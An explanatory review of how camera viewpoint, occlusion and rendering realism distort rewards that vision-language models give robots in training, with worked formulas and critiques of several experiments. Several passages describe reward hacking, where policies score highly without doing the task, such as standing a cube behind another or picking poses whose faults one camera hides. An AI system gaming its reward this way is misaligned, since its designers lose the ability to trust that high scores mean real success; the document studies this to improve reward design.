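# How camera viewpoint, occlusion and rendering realism distort rewards from vision-language models

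## How a camera image becomes a reward, and how the image can mislead

A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text together, and can compare the two or answer questions about a picture. Since 2022, roboticists have used VLMs to supply rewards for robots. The model takes a camera image and a written description of a task, and returns a score for how well they match. The score depends on the state of the task, but also on where the camera is, what blocks its view and how realistic the image looks, none of which has any bearing on whether the robot did the task.

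The rewards serve reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a single number, and training adjusts the policy so that the rewards of a whole attempt (an *episode*) add up to more. Their sum is the return,

$$g = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Much of this training happens in a *simulator*, a program that computes the physics of a robot and its surroundings and draws them as images. Failed attempts cost little there, and the program knows the exact position of every object.

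Engineers traditionally write a separate reward for each task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, gives the example of putting a bowl on a plate. The engineer codes the distance to the target, plus a success condition such as "the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open". In a simulator, the code can look these quantities up. On a physical robot, somebody has to measure them, and some goals, such as kneeling, are hard to express as a formula even in simulation. People can rate the robot's behaviour instead, but training needs a great many ratings. A VLM can produce the reward from camera images and a sentence describing the task.

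### Three ways to get the number

The simplest form uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks. One turns a text into a list of numbers, an embedding, and the other does the same for an image. Training on captioned pictures pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, who trained a simulated humanoid to kneel this way, took the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings as the reward:

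$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_L(l)\rVert \; \lVert \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\rVert}$$

Here $l$ is the task sentence, $s$ is the state of the simulated world and $\psi(s)$ is the image of that state. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. This is a *zero-shot reward* because it uses CLIP without further training on the task.

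A general-purpose VLM can also give a zero-shot reward if asked how far along the task is. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro thirty frames from a robot video and asked for a completion percentage for each. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers for every video, good or bad. So they shuffled all the frames except the first, which they kept as an anchor because many robot videos look just as plausible backwards. In the prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reprints, they also warned the model that the robot may be unskilled and may move further from the goal. On a sample from RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations, the correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames was 0.74 with the shuffled batch and −0.08 when the model was asked about one frame at a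 time.

The most specialised form is the *robot reward model*, a VLM trained further on robot videos to score success or task progress (how far the task is complete, usually from 0 to 1). Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one, *Robometer*, on over a million robot and human recordings. Progress labels for that many videos have to be easy to produce, so frame $t$ of $T$ in a successful demonstration gets the label $t/T$. The label therefore keeps rising even while the demonstrator pauses. Robometer's training set also includes failures and artificially rewound videos, partly to discourage the model from equating progress with time.

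The outputs of these models look alike but can mean different things. A score of 0.7 may be a similarity, a probability of success or the fraction of the task completed. The survey found that all of these, along with preferences and expected returns, are called rewards.

### The viewing conditions inside the formula

In the CLIP formula the camera has disappeared into $\psi$. That is fine as long as one camera films one scene in one style. To ask what happens otherwise, it helps to write the camera back in:

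$$r = F\big(l, \psi(s, v)\big)$$

$F$ is the model, whichever of the three forms it takes, and $v$ stands for the *viewing conditions*: camera position and lens, objects in the way, textures, lighting and drawing style. For a model that scores video, a sequence of such images replaces the single one. A *confound*, in these terms, is either of two faults. The score may change when only the viewing conditions change,

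$$F\big(l, \psi(s, v)\big) \neq F\big(l, \psi(s, v')\big),$$

or it may stay the same when the state changes in a way that matters to the task,

$$F\big(l, \psi(s_1, v)\big) = F\big(l, \psi(s_2, v)\big) \quad \text{although } s_1 \text{ is a success and } s_2 \text{ a failure.}$$

Both faults can come from the model or from the picture, and the remedy depends on which. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that has to put one cube on top of another. From some camera positions, the picture is nearly the same whether the first cube is on top of the second or behind it.

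Suppose a camera records 100 such pictures, identical down to the pixel, and 30 of them are of real stacks. $F$ must return the same score for all 100 because its input is the same each time. No function of the image can score the 30 stacks above the 70 failures, however large the model. At best, it can learn that pictures like this are of real stacks about 30% of the time. This is a case of *missing evidence*, where the image does not show what determines whether the task succeeded.

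Now suppose the pictures differ slightly. The cube behind looks a little smaller because it is further away, and its shadow falls on the table. The image now shows that the cubes are not stacked, so a model that still calls it a stack has *misread* the evidence. A better model, or more training on this kind of scene, can fix that. When the evidence is missing from the image, only a different input can help. Earlier frames may be enough if they show the gripper passing behind the lower cube. Otherwise the model needs another camera. As Tu and colleagues put it, knowing the camera's geometry helps a model interpret an image but cannot recover what an obstacle hides.

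A policy in training gets the same reward for the 30 as for the 70. If standing the cube behind is easier than stacking it, the reward does nothing to discourage it. This is one way *reward hacking* can arise, where a policy earns a high reward without doing the intended task.

Ordinary robot data contain plenty of poor views. Ma and colleagues ranked robot datasets by how well their model's scores followed the order of the frames. Datasets with fairly fixed cameras scored well, but DROID, a large collection of household manipulation recordings, averaged −0.01. When they looked through its low-scoring recordings, they found many in which the camera missed the robot's motion or something largely hid the arm or the objects. Nobody filmed the same executions again from a better angle, so it is unclear how much of the low score came from missing evidence and how much from the model misreading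 views that were awkward but sufficient.

### Which distortions harm learning

Some scoring errors are harmless because they don't change how policies rank. Suppose two policies each run for 100 steps, with average scores of 0.24 and 0.21 per step. Without discounting, their returns are 24 and 21. If the camera's position raises every score by 0.05, the returns become 29 and 26, and the ranking stays the same. In general, an offset $c$ adds $cT$ to the return of an episode of $T$ steps, or $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ with discounting, so every policy gains the same amount if all episodes have the same length.

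The EPIC distance, a common tool for comparing reward functions from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), treats two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by a constant, a positive scale factor or certain shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged. Rocamonde and colleagues used it to evaluate CLIP rewards, so a camera that raised all the scores by the same amount would not have changed the EPIC distance they measured.

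A constant added to every reward can still harm learning, even though it leaves the ranking unchanged. Learning algorithms estimate the long-run value of each state, and in tasks that go on indefinitely a constant $c$ shifts all those values by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100c$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state example with values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the small differences matter for choosing actions, and errors in estimating the large common part can hide them. Standard methods learned much worse when a constant shifted the rewards, and subtracting the running average reward fixed the problem. A shift can also change which actions the robot tries while learning. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) points out that a positive shift leads to more cautious behaviour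 during learning, though the best policy remains the same.

When episodes can end early, adding a constant to every score can by itself change which policy is best. Suppose one policy finishes the task in 20 steps at an average score of 0.5, ending the episode, while another hovers near the goal for 100 steps at an average of 0.4. The returns are 10 and 40, so hovering wins. Subtracting 0.6 from every score changes the returns to −2 and −20, so finishing wins, even though neither policy's behavior has changed.

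*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analyses this problem in imitation learning, where the reward comes from a network that compares the robot with an expert. In its example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal. The network gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the last and almost nothing for stepping back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's path returns about 0.77, while a policy that steps back once and repeats the first move before continuing to the goal returns about 1.06. Rewards that are always negative instead encourage the policy to end the episode early by any means. *DERAIL* (2020) has two minimal tests for this effect, one with every reward at +1 and one with every reward at −1. An algorithm biased towards long or short episodes does well on one and badly on the other.

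A progress score between 0 and 1 is never negative, so a robot that receives it as a reward at every step can collect more by hovering near the goal than by finishing and ending the episode. One remedy is to give every episode the same length, so that a robot that finishes early keeps collecting the high score of the finished task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calls this common practice in learning from preferences. Kostrikov and colleagues instead had their network learn a reward for the time after the episode ends, which many methods set to zero. A third option is to reward the change in score from one step to the next. A constant offset in the score then cancels, at least without discounting, but an offset that appears partway through because the arm has moved in front of the camera does not.

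**A success threshold** makes the absolute level of the score matter as well. If the training program stops an episode when the score passes 0.8, a camera that adds 0.1 turns a score of 0.75 into a false success. In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues trained a real robot with a rival model that often gave the maximum score for the wrong object. Those scores ended episodes too soon and rewarded the mistake, and the robot succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 85% when trained with Robometer. A score that the camera pushes past the threshold would also end episodes too soon and reward failure, though the errors in this experiment came from misrecognising the task, not from the camera.

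When cameras differ between episodes, the offset they add to the reward also varies, so a mediocre attempt filmed from a favorable angle can outscore a good one filmed from a worse angle. If the camera varies at random during training, this variation acts as noise and averages out over enough episodes. It doesn't average out when sorting recorded attempts into good and bad, because each attempt is scored from only one viewpoint, so the sorting will partly select for camera position.

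A distortion that reorders states is harmful even with one fixed camera and equal episode lengths. If an image with the gripper in front of the cube scores higher than an image of the finished stack, a policy that can reach both has a reason to stop in the wrong one. (Keeping the order of states is not always enough either. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 beat scores of 0.1 and 0.8 in total; square them all, which preserves their order, and the second pair wins.)

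Ma and colleagues saw a similar problem on a two-armed robot. They used the model's scores to decide which steps of human demonstrations a policy should imitate most closely. Compared with plain imitation, success fell from 6 to 4 out of 10 for opening a drawer and from 7 to 4.67 for removing gears. In both tasks, the overhead camera lacked the resolution to show progress. Success rose from 6.5 to 9 for closing a laptop, where the scores followed the order of the frames much better. Ten trials per task is weak evidence for any single comparison, but across the seven tasks, gains tended to be larger where the scores followed the frame order better.

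### What the usual measures can miss

*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and true progress, so lower is better. It does not separate harmless errors from harmful ones. Predictions that are all 0.1 too high have the same MAE, 0.1, as predictions that alternate between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low, though only the second set can have the order wrong. MAE can also reward a worse estimate when the image lacks the evidence needed to judge progress. On the 100 identical cube pictures, a model that always answers 0.3, the average true value, has an MAE of 0.42, while one that always answers 0 has an MAE of 0.30. The "true" value is also sometimes an assumption. Tu and colleagues had no measured progress for their real-robot recordings, so they let the label rise in a straight line with time until 95% of the episode.

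*Kendall's tau* measures how well the predictions order a set of items. It is the number of pairs they put in the right order, minus the number they put in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The items may be moments within one execution or the final scores of several executions. A model can do well on the first test and still fail to rank a failed execution below a successful one. Most of these papers use tau-a, which counts pairs with equal true values in the denominator, so a model can't reach 1 on a video with long pauses. Tau also ignores the level and spacing of the scores. A model whose scores rise from 0.50 to 0.52 in perfect order gets a tau of 1 but would never trigger a success threshold of 0.8.

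*Macro-F1* measures how well the model detects rises and falls in progress. F1 combines precision (the share of reported falls that were real) with recall (the share of real falls that the model reported), and Macro-F1 averages the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. In the survey's benchmark, about nine in ten changes are rises. A program that always answers "rising" therefore gets an F1 of about 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls. Its average of 0.47 beat half of the specialised models that worked from a single camera, so the score for falls should have its own column. Macro-F1 also ignores the size of a change, and it counts an unchanged score as an error even when the camera shows nothing and leaving the score unchanged is sensible.

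*Correlation with elapsed time*, often called value-order correlation, checks whether later frames of a successful demonstration score higher. Ma and colleagues introduced it as a rank correlation, while both Liang papers use Pearson correlation. It is popular because it needs no labels, but it is the weakest of the four measures. In the survey, Liang and colleagues included a control that ignores the video and reports only how much time has passed. It scored a perfect 1.000, higher than all the real models, but its Kendall's tau was zero. Trained models can show a similar pattern. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary VLM on a dataset of robot failures for the Robometer paper, its correlation with time reached 0.73, but its tau for ranking failed and successful runs was only 0.10. The measure also makes little sense for tasks like wiping or stirring, where the frames have no single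 right order.

None of the four can distinguish evidence missing from the image from evidence the model misread, because each compares the score with a task state that the camera may not have shown. Separating the two requires a test that keeps the state fixed and changes the view. Tu and colleagues compute the spread of a model's scores for the same moment across several cameras, which directly captures the first kind of confound. A small spread doesn't prove that the reward is good, because a model that scores everything 0.5 has a spread of zero. To complement this, annotators for the survey's benchmark labelled what happened and, separately, whether each camera view showed enough to judge it.

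## CLIP rewards for a mountain car and a kneeling humanoid

Some of the earliest controlled evidence that viewing conditions affect a VLM reward comes from two 2023 experiments by Rocamonde and colleagues. They kept the task and the physics the same, changed how the simulator drew the scene, and trained a policy again. They used the largest public CLIP model of the time, and newer papers such as *VLM-AR3L* (2026) now use their method as a baseline. People still follow their advice on graphics, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the reported percentages.

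### The mountain car

Mountain car is a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gather speed. The usual version draws the hill as a thin curve on a white background. Rocamonde and colleagues made a second version with textures on the mountain and the car. The task sentence was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag".

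Before training anything, they plotted CLIP's score against the car's horizontal position $x$, with the flag at about $x = 0.5$. With plain graphics, the score peaked in roughly the right place, but the rest of the curve was poorly shaped and did little to guide a car out of the valley. With textures, the curve's shape was much better, provided they also applied a correction called goal-baseline regularization. When the correction was strong, the curve resembled the hill. This shape suits the task because a reward that follows height also rewards the car for backing up the left slope to gather speed.

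The training results matched the curves. With textures, the policy reached 100% success at most strengths of the correction, but the team could not train a successful policy with plain graphics. A car parked at the flag in the plain version would have earned about the highest score available, so the main problem was that the scores along the way did not lead the learner there.

This comparison is more trustworthy because Rocamonde and colleagues stopped episodes from ending early. Mountain car episodes normally end when the car reaches the flag, and episodes of cart-pole, a companion exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, end when the pole drops. Those endings leak information about success. In cart-pole, for example, any positive reward teaches the policy to keep the pole up. With the early endings removed, a car that reached the flag stayed there. However, the paper doesn't report the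 number of training runs (*seeds*, after the random numbers that start each run) or how close the plain version came to succeeding.

### Goal-baseline regularization

CLIP's embedding of a picture depends on everything in it, including colours and background. Goal-baseline regularization tries to discount whatever has nothing to do with the task. It needs a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal: "a car in the mountain", or for the humanoid just "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the picture, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the straight line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The reward is

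$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\, \text{proj}_L \mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\text{proj}_L \mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line nearest to $\mathbf{s}$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary cosine reward. At $\alpha = 1$ only the position along the line counts.

The effect is easier to see after splitting the distance into two perpendicular parts. Let $d$ be the distance from $\mathbf{b}$ to $\mathbf{g}$, let $t$ be the picture's position along the line (0 at the baseline, 1 at the goal), and let $h$ be its distance from the line. Then Pythagoras gives

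$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-t)^2 d^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 h^2\right].$$

The first term measures how far the picture has moved from the baseline towards the goal. The second covers everything else in the picture, and regularization shrinks it, to a quarter of its unregularized size at $\alpha = 0.5$.

Suppose $d^2 = 0.2$, and two drawings of the same state both have $t = 0.5$, but $h^2$ is 1.4 for one and 1.5 for the other. Without regularization, their rewards are 0.275 and 0.225, a gap of 0.05 caused only by drawing style. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the gap shrinks to 0.0125. If the second drawing instead has the same $h$ as the first but shifts $t$ from 0.5 to 0.3, the reward falls by 0.024 at every value of $\alpha$.

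Regularization therefore helps only with distortions that move the image embedding off the line between the baseline and goal descriptions. A camera angle that makes a standing figure look crouched moves the embedding along that line, from "a humanoid robot" toward "a humanoid robot kneeling", so the reward rises. Regularization can also remove information that matters to the task, because the line between two sentences may not capture it. Rocamonde and colleagues note this problem, so they tuned $\alpha$ instead of setting it to 1.

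The results fit this picture of a partial remedy. Regularization did not rescue the plain mountain car. On the humanoid, it brought CLIP's scores for kneeling closer to human labels, with the largest gains for small CLIP models. But on three poses that the humanoid had failed to learn, $\alpha = 0.2$ made no clear difference and stronger settings made things worse. The headline humanoid results use no regularization at all. (In *ARM-FM* (2025), a CLIP reward with the same correction made no progress on any of the grid-world tasks.)

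### The kneeling humanoid

The main experiment used a humanoid in the MuJoCo physics simulator and described the task to CLIP as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Each policy trained for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid knelt for at least half of it, with both knees on the floor and without losing its balance.

Rocamonde and colleagues made two changes to the standard scene. They gave the body and the background more realistic colours, and they replaced the camera, which moved with the body, with a fixed one pointing slightly downwards. Then they tested what each change contributed to kneeling:

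| | Original camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Original textures | 36% | not tested |
| New textures | 91% | 100% |

On their project page, Rocamonde and colleagues call the texture change the most important one, and their paper describes the camera's contribution as modest. The jump from 36% to 91% suggests that textures mattered a great deal. The judgement about the camera is much less well supported, because only 9 percentage points were left to gain when they moved it, and the new camera gained all 9.

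The missing result, for the new camera with the original textures, could change the interpretation of the other three. If that combination had scored 45%, the new camera would add 9 points with either set of textures. If it had scored 95%, either change alone would nearly solve the task, and the textures would not be crucial. If it had scored 36%, the new camera would help only once the new textures let CLIP interpret the scene. The three known results are consistent with all of these possibilities. Each change also alters several things at once. The new textures recolour both the body and the background, and the new camera is stationary and has a different position and angle.

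The only reason the paper gives for replacing the camera is that a camera moving with the body can make some of the tasks impossible to evaluate. Two geometric effects might explain this. If the camera keeps a constant position relative to the body, the body stays in the middle of the picture, so a torso sinking from standing to kneeling height no longer appears to sink. A level camera also sinks with the body until it looks along the floor, where the nearer leg can hide the farther one. When that happens, the picture no longer shows whether both knees are on the ground.

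A camera that follows the body isn't a problem in itself. The cameras in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models* (Cachet, Dance and Sigaud, 2024) also follow the humanoid, but they are 2.65 metres away and start 35 centimetres above its centre of mass, so the whole body is usually in the picture and its upper side is partly visible even when it lies on the floor.

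Kneeling also can't have been one of the impossible tasks, since the policy reached 91% with the original camera. Rocamonde and colleagues compared the cameras only on kneeling, where the original view was mostly good enough. The gain from moving the camera could be far more than 9 points for a pose that the original view hid.

### What lies behind the percentages

Rocamonde and colleagues trained with four seeds for their main list of eight poses, kept the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward, and judged 100 episodes from it. They used two seeds to compare CLIP models of different sizes, and did not report how many they used to compare textures and cameras.

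Running 100 episodes from one policy shows how reliably that policy kneels, but little about whether a second training run would learn to kneel at all. If the 91% and the 100% come from one run each, luck could explain the difference. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between 36% and 91%, though a single run that fails to find the pose can lower a result a lot.

One of the paper's authors rated the clips, and the paper calls this protocol very basic and possibly biased. Unless the team redrew all the clips in one style, the rater could also tell from the graphics which version had produced each one.

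Success rates also reflect both the quality of the reward and the quality of the learning. A reader of the forum version of *VLM-RM*, a plain-language account of the project by Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), noticed that the humanoids tended to fall over after reaching their pose. The reply was that this was due more to the training than to the reward, because a policy that stayed in position would have received more reward, and the CLIP reward typically drops when the humanoid falls. The team had also tuned the learning algorithm's settings on kneeling, and the paper does not specify with which graphics. If they used the new graphics, the settings may have given those graphics an advantage.

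To compare CLIP models of different sizes, Rocamonde and colleagues labelled pictures of the humanoid as kneeling or not, and measured the EPIC distance between those labels and CLIP's scores. They could have tested the effects of textures and camera more directly by rendering the same poses in all four combinations and measuring the distance for each. This would have covered the untested combination without training any policies.

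### Realism or recognisability

Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that zero-shot rewards work better in more photorealistic scenes because these look more like the VLM's training images. *RMTL* (2026), which trains a simulated arm to pick up a cube, applies the same idea. It assumes that VLMs interpret raw MuJoCo images poorly and uses high-fidelity rendering to compensate.

The mountain car experiment doesn't isolate the effect of realism, however. The team added the textures to make the scene look more like a car at the peak of a mountain, which is nearly the wording of the task sentence, so the new picture was both more realistic and a better match for the word "mountain". They did not try a simple cartoon of a snowy peak, which would be recognisable without being realistic. An image can also be close to the training data without being photorealistic, since pictures collected from the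 web include plenty of drawings and cartoons.

The paper's cart-pole result counts against the stronger reading of the conjecture. The standard cart-pole picture, a box with a stick on it, is about as plain as the original mountain car. But CLIP's score always peaked with the pole upright, regularization made little difference, and training reached 100% success at most regularization strengths. Perhaps the sentence "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" worked because it describes shapes that are in the drawing, whereas only somebody who knows the mountain car task would recognise a bare curve as a mountain. Unlike realism, which explains only the mountain car result, recognisability explains both, though two toy tasks can't settle the question.

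The humanoid result is ambiguous in the same way. The new colours may have helped because they looked more natural, or because they made the limbs stand out better from the background. Later work tested the conjecture on other graphics, in grid worlds, Minecraft and household scenes.

### The hope for larger models

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger and more capable VLMs to overcome most of these limits. They trained the humanoid to kneel using four sizes of CLIP. The three smaller models gave 0% success and the largest, ViT-bigG-14, gave 100%, although the EPIC distance to human labels fell smoothly with size. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), from Google DeepMind, also found that larger models gave better rewards. Lindner and colleagues add that early trials with smaller CLIP models produced some behaviour that looked like reward hacking, which disappeared with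 larger models.

Size can plausibly help with misread evidence, though not with missing evidence. The humanoid managed "hands on hips" in 64% of episodes and "arms crossed" in none, and the authors suspect that CLIP could not tell these poses from ordinary standing, although a clear picture shows the difference. (Standing on one leg also failed completely, but there the humanoid's round feet may be to blame.)

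The experiments don't test whether larger models are less sensitive to graphics, which would require at least two model sizes, each tested with both sets of textures. The closest available comparison is between the largest model in the original scene, at 36%, and the second largest in the improved scene, at 0%. For kneeling, the increase in model size seems to have mattered more than the graphics and camera together. The 2026 survey's benchmark later provided evidence on larger checkpoints in robot reward models.

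### The same humanoid in later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of textures and cameras or tested the combination it left out. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) adopts the modified textures and camera angle to help its own visual encoder. *MVR* (2026) runs the method with ViT-H-14 to match the size of its own video model. This makes it a poor replication, because ViT-H-14 is one of the model sizes with which the humanoid never learned to kneel in the original experiment.

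Luo, He and colleagues (2024) came closest to an independent rerun in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*. They used the same size of CLIP, ViT-bigG-14, on a different MuJoCo humanoid, with green grass and a blue sky. They showed 25 paid, untrained raters one video per pose, taken from the end of the humanoid's training, and asked whether it matched the sentence describing the pose. The share who agreed was 48% for kneeling, 52% for the lotus position and 64% for the splits. Rocamonde and colleagues had reported 100% for all three.

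The original figure is the share of episodes that an author accepted, from the best checkpoint of several runs, while the rerun's figures are the share of strangers who accepted a single video. With 25 raters, the gap between 48% and 52% is one person. The rerun also used a different body, sentence ("a person kneeling") and learning algorithm, and trained for a fifth as long. Even with the new reward that Luo and colleagues proposed, only 64% of raters judged that the humanoid was kneeling. Still, the rerun suggests that the original 100% depends a good deal on the set-up and on who is judging.

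Luo and colleagues also tried the CLIP reward on twelve tasks with a simulated robot arm, where the policy received a signal whenever it succeeded. The average success rate was about 51% with the success signal alone and about 21% when the CLIP reward was added. They describe these scenes as synthetic-looking, which fits the photorealism conjecture, but they did not rerun the tasks with more realistic graphics, so the drop could have other causes.

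Cachet and colleagues provide better evidence about camera viewpoint than the kneeling experiment does. They searched 2.5 million poses of a similar humanoid, with feet and a cube added, for the one that best matched each of 256 sentences. Poses chosen from the front view alone scored an average of 0.626 from the front but only 0.584 from 45 degrees to the left. Poses chosen by their average score over three views scored 0.615 and 0.610 from the same two angles. The drop of 0.042 for the front-view poses is large compared with the 0.008 gain in average three-view score from fine-tuning the poses and then picking the best. Four other CLIP-style models that were not used to choose the poses showed the same pattern.

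The pictures explain the fall. In one yoga pose, the body hid a misplaced right leg from the front camera. In another case, the humanoid seemed to be holding a box that was well out of reach, and in some poses that looked fine from the front, it was about to topple over. Searching for the highest score from one camera favours poses whose faults that camera doesn't show, and so does training a policy on that score. Cachet and colleagues add that the scores must also depend on colours and textures, an effect they left for future research.

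## Rendering style beyond the humanoid: grid worlds, Minecraft and household scenes

If zero-shot rewards improve with photorealism, as Rocamonde and colleagues conjectured, they should be worst in games made of flat squares and simple shapes, and better graphics should help in a household simulator. Researchers have since tried VLM rewards, or something close to them, in all of these settings. Few changed only the graphics, so the effect of rendering style is usually confounded with how hard the game is or how much the model knows about it.

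### Grid worlds

Huang, Liu and colleagues trained agents in three games in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024). Minigrid is a grid world in which simple shapes represent the agent, doors and keys. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari platform game known to be hard for learning agents. The agent received a list of instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder", and a CLIP-based reward for following the current one. One version of the reward compared the instruction with the current frame, and the other with the recent stretch of play.

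Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on expert play before using it for rewards, so these rewards were not zero-shot. They considered the games too cartoonish and abstract for the pretrained model. They had 80,000 pairs of gameplay and instructions for Minigrid and Crafter, and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

To find out where the reward went wrong, they recorded where agents received it. Montezuma's Revenge shows a whole room on a fixed screen, so they could draw a heat map over it. The map showed rewards across large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. The other two games have no fixed view, so they counted the steps between the reward and the agent reaching the goal. A reward before the goal was a false positive, and it was a false negative if the agent reached the goal and the reward model failed to detect it.

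Minigrid produced many false negatives as well as false positives. Huang and colleagues attribute the false negatives to Minigrid's abstract shapes, which are unlike the images CLIP was trained on. They consider the false positives more harmful and attribute them to cosine similarity, which tends to reward play that resembles the instruction without fulfilling it. It can fail to distinguish "take the red pill" from "take the blue pill", or give a high score for the first half of a two-part task. When they took matching pairs of play and instruction and reversed the play, negated the instruction or cut either one short, the scores stayed high in all three games. Better graphics would not obviously prevent these false positives.

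The comparison between games only weakly supports the abstract-shapes explanation. On test examples, the precision of the two CLIP rewards (the share of accepted pairs that matched) was 0.73 and 0.70 in Minigrid, against 0.98 for both in Crafter. But accuracy hardly differed, at 0.92 and 0.91 in Minigrid and 0.95 and 0.90 in Crafter. Crafter is also cartoonish, so a cartoon style alone can't be the problem, at least after fine-tuning.

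The precision figures may also exaggerate the gap. The better Crafter model has a reported precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.97, which should give an F1 score of about 0.98, but its reported F1 is 0.85. Working backwards from the F1 and recall gives precisions of 0.76 for Crafter and 0.66 for Minigrid with one type of reward, and 0.62 and 0.63 with the other. An unusual averaging method might explain the mismatch, but the numbers are hard to rely on.

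The CLIP rewards hurt learning in Crafter as well as in Minigrid. With only the game's own reward, agents scored 24.9 in Minigrid and 16.8 in Crafter, on a scale that combines the success rates of all the subtasks. Adding either of the two CLIP rewards lowered the score, to 12.4 and 19.4 in Minigrid (losses of 50% and 22%) and to 9.4 and 10.8 in Crafter (losses of 44% and 36%).

Huang and colleagues also recovered much of the lost performance in Minigrid without changing the graphics. They gave the reward only once per instruction, only above a strict threshold, and made it smaller for instructions that CLIP seemed to recognise all the time. The Minigrid scores rose from 12.4 to 37.5 and from 19.4 to 33.6, well above the score without any CLIP reward.

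These results don't separate the effect of drawing style from that of task difficulty, because the games also differ in their tasks, instructions and amount of training data, and Huang and colleagues did not redraw any of them in another style. Their explanation for the false negatives is plausible but untested.

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) includes the kind of control missing here. Its agent learns repeatedly from stored episodes, and a VLM prioritizes parts of them. One experiment altered the pictures given to the VLM but left the game and the agent's own view unchanged. One alteration replaced the objects' pictures with misleading ones, so that a key looked like lava or a door like a box. The other replaced them with abstract, high-contrast patterns. Both slowed learning and lowered the final success rate, whereas agents succeeded nearly every time when the VLM received the original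 pictures.

The task never changed, so the pictures must have caused the difference. The VLM here sets priorities for learning rather than rewards, but it has to recognise the same events. Recognisability explains the result better than photorealism does, because the original pictures were game sprites and worked very well as long as a key was recognisable.

### Minecraft

Minecraft's world is three-dimensional, but its cows, spiders and oceans are made of blocks. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the game to compare ordinary CLIP with MineCLIP, a version trained on Minecraft videos. They collected more than 730,000 YouTube videos of people playing and narrating, and took 640,000 short clips with the words spoken over them. They fine-tuned the last layers of CLIP's two networks on these pairs and added a component that combines 16 consecutive frames. One variant of MineCLIP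 averages the frames, and the other uses attention layers, which can take the frames' order into account.

Agents were trained on these rewards in twelve tasks. In eight of them, the game can detect success, so agents could also be trained on that signal alone. For nine of the tasks, the table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Success signal only | Ordinary CLIP | MineCLIP, averaging | MineCLIP, attention |
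|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 64.5 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Fight a spider | 47.8 | 0.0 | 60.1 | 80.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 8.8 | 0.0 | 72.3 | 47.3 |
| Find a Nether portal | – | 26.3 | 89.8 | 37.4 |
| Find an ocean | – | 9.9 | 54.3 | 33.4 |
| Dig a hole | – | 0.0 | 88.1 | 91.6 |
| Lay a carpet | – | 0.0 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

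Ordinary CLIP failed completely in all eight tasks that the game can check. In the spider fight, it did worse than no extra reward. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's creatures look so different from real animals that CLIP's scores mislead the agent. A CLIP reward also lowered the success of a simulated robot arm in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

The averaging variant of MineCLIP complicates this explanation. It had learned from the same Minecraft videos, yet it did almost as badly as ordinary CLIP with cows and sheep. Being used to blocky cows was clearly not enough there. The attention variant did much better, which suggests that those tasks depend on following a movement over time. In the two fights, on the other hand, the averaging variant reached 60% and 72% where ordinary CLIP got nothing, so Minecraft training did make a large difference. (The results vary a lot between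 runs. The 47.8% for the spider has a standard deviation of 33.8 points.)

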